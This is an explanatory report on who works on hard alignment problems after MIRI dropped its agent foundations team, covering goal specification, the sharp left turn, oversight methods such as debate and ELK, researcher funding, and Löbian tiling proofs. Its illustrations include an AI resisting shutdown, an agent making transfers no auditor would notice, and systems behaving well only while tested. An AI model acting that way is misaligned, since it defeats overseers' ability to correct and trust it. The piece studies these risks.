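# Who works on the alignment problems that pessimists consider central, after MIRI's turn away from them

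## The problems, and the team that stopped working on them

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Most alignment researchers today work empirically. They train and test existing models, look inside them and fix the problems they find. A minority thinks these methods will not be ready in time for systems much more capable than people. The best-known of these pessimists are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. From 2013, MIRI focused mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and optimization are. This research is meant to give the builders of a very capable system some way to direct what it pursues. In June 2024, MIRI parted ways with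 its agent foundations team.

### Four problems

Goal specification means stating or teaching a goal so that a strong optimizer pursuing it does what people meant. Suppose a hospital gives a scheduling system the sole goal of shortening its waiting list. A modestly capable system fills cancelled appointments. A more capable one finds that patients drop off the list when their referral lacks a form, so it starts asking for more forms. The length of the list was a decent proxy for good care until a system searched hard for ways to shorten the list.

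Searching harder makes this worse. A plan's proxy score can be written as U = V + E, where V is the plan's real worth and E is the error in the score. A system that picks the highest U from many plans selects for both high V and high E. If V and E are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero with the same spread, then on average half of the winning score is error. If very large errors are more common than very large benefits, almost all of an extreme score can be error. One fallback is corrigibility, a system's willingness to let its overseers correct it or shut it down. But a scheduler can't shorten lists once it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

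Ontology identification means finding which parts of an AI's internal model of the world correspond to the things humans care about. The usual example is a machine whose designers want it to make as much diamond as possible and nothing else. Diamond has an exact definition, a lattice of carbon atoms each bonded to four others, so the goal is easy to state. But the designers still have to connect that goal to something inside the machine, and a trained network is made of unlabeled numbers. The machine may model matter as quantum fields, with no separate entry for atoms. Or it may start with atoms and later adopt better physics, leaving the goal attached to a part of the model it no longer uses. The problem is even harder for "person", which has no agreed definition to start from.

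Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave the name "sharp left turn" to a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize suddenly and widely while its alignment does not. For example, an accounting agent might never move money without approval. If its overseers caught every unapproved transfer during training, its record would look the same whether it cared about permission or merely avoided detection. Suppose its abilities then jumped, and it could see which transfers no auditor would notice. Its accounting skill would carry over to the new situation, because arithmetic works the same way everywhere. Whether its restraint carried over would depend on which motive training had produced, and its overseers couldn't tell that from its record.

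The last problem is how to get a theoretical guarantee for AI, meaning a proof that a system, or the process that trains it, meets a stated standard under stated assumptions. For example, a proof can show that a sorting program sorts every list, not just the ones it was tested on, provided the computer executes the program as written. Pessimists want guarantees because testers can't recreate in advance the situation they fear, in which an AI has become more capable than its testers, and because a system that can recognize a test can behave well until the test ends. The difficulty lies in the assumptions and the standard. Nobody has yet written "does not harm people" in a form that could be the conclusion of a useful theorem about a large neural network.

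### Why pessimists think these decide the outcome

Current chatbots invent citations, flatter their users and sometimes give dangerous advice. Developers notice, retrain the model and release another version. This works because the failures are visible and people survive them. Pessimists expect it to stop working for a superintelligent system, one that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, because its first serious failure might leave nobody able to retrain it. The outcome would then depend on the goals the system has when correction stops working, and all four problems relate to those goals.

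Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who said he could not speak for Yudkowsky, explained the reasoning in a discussion under MIRI's late 2025 fundraising appeal. He argued that a system able to end wars or invent longevity technology would have to be very good at planning and persuasion in the real world, and that building such a system is many orders of magnitude easier if it does not have to care about human flourishing. He thinks this holds for any architecture, and that deep learning makes the problem worse because developers grow these systems through training instead of assembling them from parts they understand. He compares this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will win even though nobody can predict the middle of the game.

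Others in the discussion were not persuaded. One objected that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than MIRI's public position, which is that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. This commenter said that an unsafe AI might do limited damage, bargain with people, or have no goals and work as a tool, and that only the details of how real systems function could rule these cases out. Another commenter quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier points out that the most capable systems learn from human writing and so take in human values and ways of thinking, which might count against MIRI's forecast.

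Sabien answered that deception, hacking and brittle proxies, which MIRI had warned of for years, have since appeared in real models. This supports part of the argument, that training can leave a system with aims nobody chose. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same failing in a far stronger system would be fatal or only damaging, and on that question both camps rely mainly on reasoning from first principles. Still, a reader who puts the danger well below MIRI's estimate can want somebody to work on the four problems, and for about a decade MIRI was the obvious candidate.

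### How MIRI left

MIRI's focus began to shift long before the team was gone. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the breadth of human ability, would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. That year MIRI took on projects that it described in its own review as having "a much greater reliance on hands-on programming".

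Companies train modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. In these projects, Soares and his colleagues looked for different foundations, practical enough to build on and transparent enough to align. In December 2020, he wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the attempt had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame. Slow progress was part of the problem. He argued that the field had a deadline and that it was better to drop a project moving too slowly to meet it.

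That admission was not a verdict on agent foundations, which had continued alongside the engineering push with a smaller share of the institute's attention. The public work that MIRI singled out as its most interesting of 2020 came from agent foundations. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames dealt with the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The standard model assumes two separate things joined by a fixed channel for inputs and outputs, but Garrabrant treated the boundary as dependent on how one divides up the physical situation. This matters for an AI because it is part of the world it acts on and can alter its own machinery. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a framework for reasoning when the true environment may be missing from the hypotheses under consideration. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning spreads probability over a set of hypotheses and gives its strongest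 guarantees when the truth is in the set, which a machine smaller than the universe cannot count on. Both lines of work try to define precisely what a guarantee about an agent in the real world would cover, though neither provides a method for building a safe system.

MIRI (2024) dates the first cuts to its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and its turn towards raising awareness and governance research to 2023. Between those dates its leaders looked for a better technical plan and did not find one they believed in. Two things then changed their view of where effort could be useful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which shortened the time they thought was left. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years to AGI. The public was also more willing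 to listen than MIRI had assumed. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most viewed page for a week, and in May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication now came first. Harlan Stewart, who had just joined to write its newsletter, explained that the leadership had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier development for a very long time. One dissenter at MIRI argued that research was where it had the most to offer over the medium to long term, and that the theoretical work could inform safety standards. The January plan still included research, including alignment research, as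 the last of its three objectives.

The agent foundations team lasted almost six more months. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had come to doubt that such work could yield significant results within the time they expected to have. MIRI's leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that MIRI would host financially, with its own restricted funds. They rejected both options, and MIRI gave no reason in the newsletter beyond saying that parting ways "made the most sense".

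Abram Demski, who was on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it. The decision and the job search that followed had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and by August he had no funding.

In the comments under a copy of the newsletter, a reader asked why an organization that wanted a pause would stop supporting the research a pause is supposed to make time for. A MIRI staff member replied with a fuller reason in the thread under MIRI's announcement. He wrote that the leadership lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep paying for it, though he considered its existence net-positive. He added that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and that he expected it to sponsor other directions later. MIRI decided to spend its money elsewhere without concluding that the work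 was worthless.

His reply doesn't fully answer the reader's objection. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and would rather people enhance human cognition first and leave the problem to the smarter humans who result. On that view, a few years of theory now would achieve little. But the reader had already pointed out that those smarter humans would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to start from. Another commenter at first thought the closure was a serious mistake, but changed his mind after talking to the team. His argument, which depends on someone providing a separate organization for the work, is that researchers might do better there than in one that has no hope for their subject.

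Opinion of the team's output stayed high within MIRI. An employee giving a personal view in the late-2025 discussion under MIRI's appeal called it "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to later discussion of agency. The same employee thought that MIRI's large, ambitious research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The praise comes from a colleague, and influencing a discussion is a lesser achievement than finding a method that would align a machine. It also doesn't address the leadership's complaint, which was about speed. In its December 2024 account, MIRI said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

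At the end of 2025 MIRI was still supporting "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but nearly all its public work now has another purpose. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a quarterly update, describes the institute's work since the 2024 pivot as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt. MIRI's six new research papers that quarter went to a workshop on technical AI governance, the study of how states could monitor and limit AI development. The latest posts on its site in autumn 2026 were also about policy and outreach.

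A halt would not solve any of the four problems, and MIRI's staff accept that a technical solution will be needed eventually. MIRI's reason for leaving was not that it thought someone else was handling the work. Others have continued parts of it, some under the old name and some with quite different methods. Has their work replaced what was lost when MIRI withdrew, and is it enough?

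## Four views on whether the gap has been filled

Researchers who agree about what happened at MIRI still disagree about whether it left a gap. Some say hardly anyone works on the four problems. Others reply that plenty of people do, in fields that never used MIRI's vocabulary. Many experimenters think researchers can now learn more from studying real models than they could from this kind of theory. MIRI's own leaders think no team anyone could realistically assemble would finish in time.

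### The hard problems are neglected

Soares held this view two years before MIRI closed its team. In July 2022 he went through about fifteen approaches to alignment and asked whether each one, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help people keep an AI pointed at a chosen goal through a sharp left turn. He wrote most of the survey as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misreading some of them.

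One group wanted to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares answered that "tell the truth" is a goal like any other, and harder to define than "make diamonds". He thought anyone who could reliably give a very capable system that goal would already have solved the problem. Another plan, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), was to train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any thought of deceiving its overseers. Soares expected the second system to lose track of the first when the first suddenly became more capable. If it kept up, people would still need a way to keep the second system honest. The engineer Eric Drexler hoped to divide AI into narrow services, none with goals for the future. Soares thought that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain the whole alignment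 problem.

By Soares's count, three approaches that MIRI supported attacked some part of the hard problem, as did John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. But Soares doubted that idea, and Wentworth was mostly working on something else. Soares thought very ambitious work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, might also qualify. In his view, at least nine of the other approaches either took the hard part for granted or tried to get round it. He predicted "death by problem not assailed", without calling the problem extraordinarily hard.

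A weakness of his test is that someone who doesn't expect a sharp left turn has no reason to grade plans by it. A researcher on the truthfulness project agreed that the project had never aimed at the hard part, but he rejected the criticism. He wrote that he couldn't yet see that part clearly enough to attack it and preferred to build up the knowledge around it first. Soares also mentioned that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, almost everyone whose work he thought would help if it succeeded, which left the researchers he most approved of unusually dependent on one institute.

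Wentworth tried to explain the neglect in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem he published in December 2024. He compared most of the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He attributes part of the problem to selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, realizes that she has no idea how to make progress and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether those results bear on human survival. Wentworth thinks companies select in a similar way, because a chief executive who wants to build AGI quickly will favour the safety theorist whose views allow it.

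His other mechanism operates within one person's thinking. Carol, also working on ELK, notices that an AI able to tamper with its sensors could hide its failures, so her usual method of finding an error and fixing it would stop working. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to an easier version of the problem. She justifies the choice afterwards, perhaps by telling herself that the easier version is a useful step or that later AI systems will do the rest.

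Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience do find ways to start on the hard problems. He blames the field's reliance on undergraduates from effective altruism student clubs. He would also let the new recruits form their own community, and he cites ILIAD, a conference for alignment theorists, as a small example.

Neither mechanism proves that researchers are wrong to do the easy work. Wentworth concedes this about selection. He assumes that most researchers work on easy problems instead of the central ones, and refers doubters to earlier essays. One later reviewer accused him of misstating the technical background of trainees at MATS, a mentoring programme. Another found the account of flinching insightful but thought that researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without facing the whole problem directly.

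Leo Gao, a machine learning researcher, agreed in the comments that most work on current models is streetlighting. But he accused Wentworth of a nirvana fallacy, dismissing real progress because it fell short of an ideal. He compared this to the position of language researchers who used to insist that neural networks only matched surface patterns, and that scaling them up was therefore no progress towards intelligence. They were partly right that the networks were shallow, but scaling them up was still progress. Gao thinks that at least 90 percent of the papers at a leading machine learning conference are useless for building AGI, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast.

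Wentworth replied that the problem in alignment is that the bad work gets the attention. Gao answered that this had also happened in capabilities research, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed the early paper on how performance improves with scale. Wentworth conceded that interpretability might be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

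The complaint was still current in June 2026, when two safety researchers published *PSA*, a short notice that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They took no position on whether this is bad, don't work on the problem themselves, and later called their original title needlessly provocative. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *What just happened?* (2026), arguing that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If he is right, growth in the number of people who call themselves alignment researchers is little evidence that the four problems are getting any attention.

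### The work goes on under other names

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected to Wentworth's essay even though, as one of ILIAD's organizers, he was among the people it praised. He called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and listed work he valued, including AI debate and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can interpret more easily. He also thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and perhaps crucial. But if it ever succeeds, he expects that to happen through contact with ordinary machine learning, and he worries that contempt for the mainstream makes theory harder to defend.

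People with this view don't look for a successor to MIRI's team. The four problems apply to any powerful agent, but the most capable systems built so far are trained neural networks. A mathematician who works out why a network behaves differently outside its training data is studying whether its aims will carry over to new situations, even if she has never heard of the sharp left turn.

Learning theory is the clearest case. Singular learning theory studies how the geometry of a network's possible settings affects what the network learns. Computational mechanics studies what a system must track internally to predict its data as well as possible. In a 2026 discussion of the field's history, one participant named both as parts of technical safety that seemed real, along with some multi-agent game theory and attempts to define an agent using diagrams of cause and effect. Another participant counted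 the last two as agent foundations and said that none of the four had needed hands-on work with language models. Wentworth called everything on Gao's list of promising topics basically useless except singular learning theory.

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have long studied what a weak checker can verify about the claims of a much stronger prover. People overseeing an AI more capable than themselves are in the checker's position. Debate builds on this idea by having two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than either of them. The judge can learn from the argument if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, works on the related problem of finding mathematical explanations of a network's behaviour that are less strict than proofs but still reliable enough to use.

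Some critics say that language models have made alignment theory outdated, because companies built very capable systems without any theory of intelligence. A theorist who defended ARC's work in 2026 replied that he had predicted this ten years earlier, when he argued that large neural networks might reach AGI without new ideas about how intelligence works and that alignment research should concentrate on that possibility. He saw no need to change course, and ARC's methods are meant to apply to language models.

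Verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires, also has supporters. One person replied to Soares that he had already designed an agent with a provable guarantee that, if its designers set one parameter high enough, it would not try to kill everyone and would still eventually match or exceed human intelligence. His proof's main assumption is that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The design also needs far too much computation to run and might need an enormously long period of training. He considered these problems for computer science, not philosophy, and could not understand why almost nobody in the effective altruism community discussed his result. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism tries to do without his main assumption, so research in MIRI's former subject and in this newer one addresses the same weak point.

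It is harder to settle whether these fields describe an AI at the right level. One critic argued that people can explain a calculator by its transistors, but someone who wants to understand arithmetic should study numbers. He thought a theory of a network's internal numbers could likewise be correct and still miss what the system wants. A researcher replied that ignoring the lower level is dangerous, because an AI that understood it better than people do could exploit it without their noticing. The critic answered that understanding a hostile AI at that level wouldn't let people stop it anyway, and that they need to know how to make an AI that doesn't want to exploit them.

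Another commenter raised a narrower objection to debate. Debate produces a signal for training a system, but even if the signal is accurate, the system can come out of training with goals of its own, so debate alone doesn't solve alignment. Its defenders also need an argument about how training shapes goals, which takes them back to learning theory.

### Experiments on real models will be enough

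Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that nobody, including the theorists, was on track to solve alignment. He respected Christiano but described ARC as trying to solve the problem with "galaxy-brained math proofs". He argued that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expected the same of alignment. He was very doubtful about MIRI's style of work and thought nobody could solve alignment in isolation from actual machine learning systems.

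Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Aschenbrenner accepted that this would fail once people could no longer judge the answers. He called it embarrassing that the best available plan was to improvise and get help from the first AGI systems. He wanted billion-dollar projects with the best machine learning researchers in the world. His favourite example was an experiment that tried to detect whether a language model was being honest without using human judgments of its answers. Its designers had thought about which methods might still work on superhuman systems, then tested one on a model they had. Aschenbrenner agreed with Soares that very few people were working on the core of the problem, but disagreed about who should work on it.

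One reader was blunter in the comments on Wentworth's essay, calling agent foundations "a castle in the clouds". He said that it sometimes assumes unlimited computing power, or a strict boundary between an agent's thinking and the outside world, and that real networks have neither. This is a fair criticism of some of the older work, but less fair to Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, which try to do without such assumptions. He also said that even a correct theory of agents is no use without a way to apply it to a trained network, and this complaint holds up better.

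By 2026, some researchers had concluded that existing methods were good enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told the news site Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that he had left his AI safety job the previous December because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment research. He argues that language models learn from so much human writing that they come out of that stage already understanding human values fairly well. He also argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still recover. New models are expensive, improve rather slowly during training and have so far arrived in a smooth sequence, so he thinks no single model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

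Others have moved in the same direction. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress, from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. His colleague Evan Hubinger values model organisms, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to see which treatments work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that simple ways of using weaker AI to help supervise stronger AI worked better than he expected.

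The same people qualify this optimism. Leike told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode", because its models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agreed that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial untested problem, and Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. MIRI's argument is about such systems. Several autonomous hacking incidents later in 2026 showed that current training doesn't reliably keep AI agents within their limits. People survived the incidents and can learn from them, as Garriga-Alonso would expect, but it's still unknown whether they would survive a similar failure in a much more capable system.

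Supporters of experiments also appeal to history. One argued in 2026 that almost every science since the eighteenth century grew out of trial and error, with theory coming later. His opponents cited as counterexamples the atomic bomb and general relativity, which Einstein worked out mostly from general principles. He had also claimed that Enrico Fermi's group built the first nuclear reactor without a developed theory. When another commenter listed how much the group already knew, he admitted the mistake and said his claim applied instead to the cruder experiments of 1939–1941. Another reply pointed out that after an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, the survivors could go on experimenting.

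### No team would finish in time

In his 2022 survey, Soares estimated that research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's, at the pace of the previous decade, would take about a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He thought three to six people were doing this research. Taken literally, these estimates imply 300 to 600 person-years of work, which fifty people could finish in six to twelve years. The MIRI researchers polled in autumn 2023 gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, so fifty people might barely have finished in time.

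In practice the sum is too generous. New people need years of technical study before they can contribute, as Wentworth found when he tried to train some. Theoretical work is also hard to divide up, because one person often has to define something before anyone else can prove anything about it. And the deadline gets closer while the team is hiring. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger would sensibly conclude that people should postpone the deadline, because they can't meet it by hiring.

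Supporters of a halt don't have to be very hopeful about governments. One commenter in 2026 thought alignment by experiment was more likely to fail than an agreement not to build superintelligence, but called this a judgment call. A critic of Aschenbrenner argued that alignment may be impossible even in principle, since people, companies and states don't share one set of values for an AI to adopt. He feared that the promise of a technical solution encourages the industry to press ahead. Another commenter replied that a superintelligence faithful to the wishes of almost any single psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans, and far better than extinction.

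Soares used to be sceptical about a halt. In the 2022 survey he wrote that global coordination would count as a win but "can't be done", though he encouraged others to prove him wrong. He also argued that it would not relieve enough of the pressure, because officials couldn't tell a real solution from a bad one, building an unaligned AGI would get cheaper every year, and the world would still need a technical solution in the end. MIRI has since become more hopeful about governments, but his other objections still stand, and they are reasons to want alignment research during a halt as well as before one.

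Readers made this point to MIRI when the agent foundations team closed. One of them argued that what a delay achieves is its length multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain useful insights during it. If nobody is doing the research, that rate is zero, and a ten-year halt leaves the problem as hard as a one-year halt does. The formula omits the value of the years people get to live during the halt, but a halt that ends with the problem unsolved only postpones the danger.

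MIRI doesn't dispute this in principle. The staff member who explained the closure said the institute was open to alignment projects that would pay off only if a halt happened. MIRI's leaders would rather leave the problem to enhanced humans, an idea Soares encouraged in 2022, though he doubted there was time for it.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as work on the same problem. Soares counts a project only if its success would help with a system whose abilities have suddenly jumped. Wentworth asks whether a result will still matter once the rest of the solution exists, which is hard to judge when nobody knows what the rest is. Others have a different target. According to one commenter, ARC would be content with a model that secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips, provided it reliably followed its specification and never acted on the wish.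 People who only need the AI to behave will call that a solution, while those who think alignment means giving an AI good goals will say it avoids the problem.

People also disagree about how many researchers would be enough, partly because they picture research differently. If researchers are all working on parts of one project, adding people finishes it sooner. Soares's remarks suggest that success depends more on trying many different approaches in the hope that one works. He wrote that a hundred largely unrelated approaches, with two hundred people working on them, might put the odds in humanity's favour even if he doubted each one. If, for illustration, each approach had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 5 percent with five approaches and 63 percent with a hundred. But if the same mistaken assumption about minds would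 ruin all of them, trying a hundred would be little better than trying one.

Any such effort would need lasting money and institutions. A researcher working on a hard problem may have no results for years, and from outside she can be hard to distinguish from one who is making no progress. Wentworth's Alice loses her funding even when the funder has judged her correctly. A commenter on his essay asked whether any large funder can tell a serious attempt at the hard problems from other research. Another person, writing in 2026, blamed the field's dependence on one dominant funder with strong views. MIRI was the main exception for about a decade, until its own leaders lost hope in the work. Other theorists may have more secure backing, but a grant programme whose funders want results in two years will attract people like Bob.

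AI labour could make the shortage of people matter much less. Wentworth listed the hope that future AI will solve the hard problems among the excuses people make when they flinch from them. Aschenbrenner took the idea more seriously but saw a difficulty. He imagined a future model that proposes a new kind of AI, along with a method for aligning it, in hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no person can follow. People could ask the model whether the method works, but they would need a reason to believe the answer. A small number of specialists might direct an enormous amount of such work if people can check it reliably, but otherwise more AI labour would produce more proposals that nobody knows how to judge.

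## Where MIRI's agent foundations researchers went

MIRI's former agent foundations researchers spent about two years on separate grants. By early September 2026, three of them, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, had joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit that opened that June.

### Two years on separate grants

In August 2024 Demski, who posts online as abramdemski, had been out of work for a little over a month. He decided to continue the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had told him to. He opened a Patreon account because he would rather take money from people who valued his work than keep justifying it in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest rate to earn a salary.

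Others were trying to bring the team under one organization. The commenter who had changed his mind about the closure spent weeks looking for a charity to handle the researchers' money and advising them on how to set up the organization. They hadn't agreed on a leader or an agenda, and another commenter thought nobody should press them to, so an umbrella body for individual researchers seemed the natural first step. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. One of the people involved expected the researchers to keep applying separately.

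The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) assesses applications for donors such as the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and its published list shows that support was uneven. Besides AFFINE and Eisenstat, SFF backed Dovetail, a small research group, and James Payor, another theorist who works on how an AI could trust its successors.

| Recipient | 2024 round | 2025 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
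| AFFINE | none listed | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| Eisenstat's research | $103,000 | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| Payor's research | none listed | $202,000 | $207,000 |
| Dovetail | none listed | none listed | $1,019,000 |

AFFINE received less grant money over two rounds than Eisenstat did in 2025 alone. MIRI had declined to host the team as a group, but it was the receiving charity for Eisenstat's 2026 grant and for part of his earlier ones.

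Demski was still looking for funding in November 2024, when he offered in *Seeking Collaborators* to work without pay, mentoring volunteers at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He knew of nobody else still working on his main problem.

Distance from former colleagues may also have slowed him. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) recalls giving a talk at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where Garrabrant became excited about a way to improve his theorems. Demski soon had a strong idea for a proof but didn't work on it seriously for some time. This is weak evidence, since people who share an office also put ideas aside.

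Independence also let Demski work in the open, as he had wanted to. Secret research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The researchers there understood that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but he never knew what. He also thought that secrecy slowed research a good deal by cutting it off from outside feedback, though some at MIRI disagreed. After leaving, he experimented with research calls that anyone could attend, gave a public lecture series and published his theorems. He became a mentor at MATS, whose *Abram Demski* page listed him as a research scientist at AFFINE.

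### Why a program can't vouch for its own copy

Demski mainly works on a problem called tiling. A property of an agent tiles if the agent would not choose to remove it from later versions of itself, so that it repeats over time like a tile across a floor. If an AI would delete its own safety constraints at the first opportunity, its designers have to work against it to make sure it never gets that opportunity. The agent can easily copy the property, but tiling is still difficult because the agent has to trust a successor at least as intelligent as itself, whose actions it can't predict in detail.

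Early work on tiling used agents that act on mathematical proofs, and it was obstructed by a theorem of logic. Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a toy problem to explain the obstacle. A program is either offered chocolate or shown another program's source code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants it to take the chocolate and to accept a wide range of successors, as long as every later program in the chain also takes the chocolate. Chocolate stands for whatever safe behaviour the designer cares about.

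A program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Payor avoids circularity by requiring that every program in a chain of accepted successors takes the chocolate, however long the chain grows. The obvious design always takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y if and only if it can prove that Y is good from some fixed set of axioms, T. This condition is written □good(Y), where □P means "T proves P". If everything T proves is true, this program is good, and an outside observer can see that it is.

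The program itself can't see it. Suppose someone offers it an exact copy of itself as a successor. To accept, it has to prove from T that the copy is good, and therefore that every successor the copy accepts is good:

for every program Y, □good(Y) → good(Y)

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T can prove that this Y is not good, so "Y is good" is equivalent to a contradiction, written ⊥. For this Y, the line above becomes □⊥ → ⊥, so T would have to prove that it never proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So if T proved □⊥ → ⊥, T would prove a contradiction. If T is consistent, it therefore contains no proof that the program is good, and the program rejects its own copy.

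To prove Löb's theorem, suppose T proves □P → P. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P is true". If T proved L, it could also prove that it had proved L, and the two together would give a proof of P. By assumption, a proof of P makes P true. T therefore proves that if it proves L, then P is true. This is what L means, so T proves L, and P follows.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* defines "trust" as T proving □P → P, and "belief" as T proving P. In this sense, a reasoner can trust its proofs of a statement only if it already believes the statement, and such trust doesn't help with a successor it hasn't examined yet. A parent program can avoid this problem by using stronger axioms than its child, because stronger axioms can prove weaker ones consistent. But each generation must then use weaker axioms than the last, which is the reverse of what people expect from an AI that improves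 itself.

### Two ways round the obstacle

Payor keeps the proofs and changes what they must show. His revised definition counts a program as good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, T contains a proof that the successor is good in this same revised sense. Call this good′. The program now accepts Y if and only if □good′(Y). To accept its own copy, it has to prove:

for every program Y, □good′(Y) → □good′(Y)

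Both sides are the same, so the proof is trivial and the program accepts its copy. It also accepts every successor that the original design would have accepted.

But good′ guarantees less. It ensures only that each program in the chain comes with a proof about the next one. To conclude that they all take the chocolate, someone has to assume that T's proofs are correct, which the program still can't establish for itself. For the same reason, it rejects a successor that only proves that a proof of safety exists, without finding that proof. To accept it, the program would have to show that □□good′(Y) implies □good′(Y), which would again require trusting its own axioms.

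On his website, Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions. In the post, he calls the method brittle and says that someone proposed the idea thirteen years earlier. In an older post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a program instead accepts a successor that can't fail in fewer steps than the program itself. One reader objected that Payor's self-referring definition might have many solutions, so that agents built on different ones would distrust each other. The reader then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

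Another reader asked whether a program could accept successors that were only very likely to be safe. That depends on how the risks add up. If each program has a 0.1 percent chance of failing to pass on the safe behaviour, the behaviour has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand successors. If the risk starts at 0.1 percent and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below 0.2 percent however long the chain grows. Payor replied that logic should be able to achieve anything probabilities can achieve here, once some missing pieces are in place. He also asked why an agent should trust its probabilities about safety.

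Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling and prefers to use probabilities, because he thinks weighing expected outcomes better describes how agents behave. He would also rather prove that a whole system has some safety property than have the system prove each of its actions safe. He still sees a use for proofs when agents need to cooperate, and hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result called Payor's lemma. Payor sums up that approach as "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did".

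*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows up a 2013 remark by Stuart Armstrong, who noticed that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning but did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that later self when given the chance.

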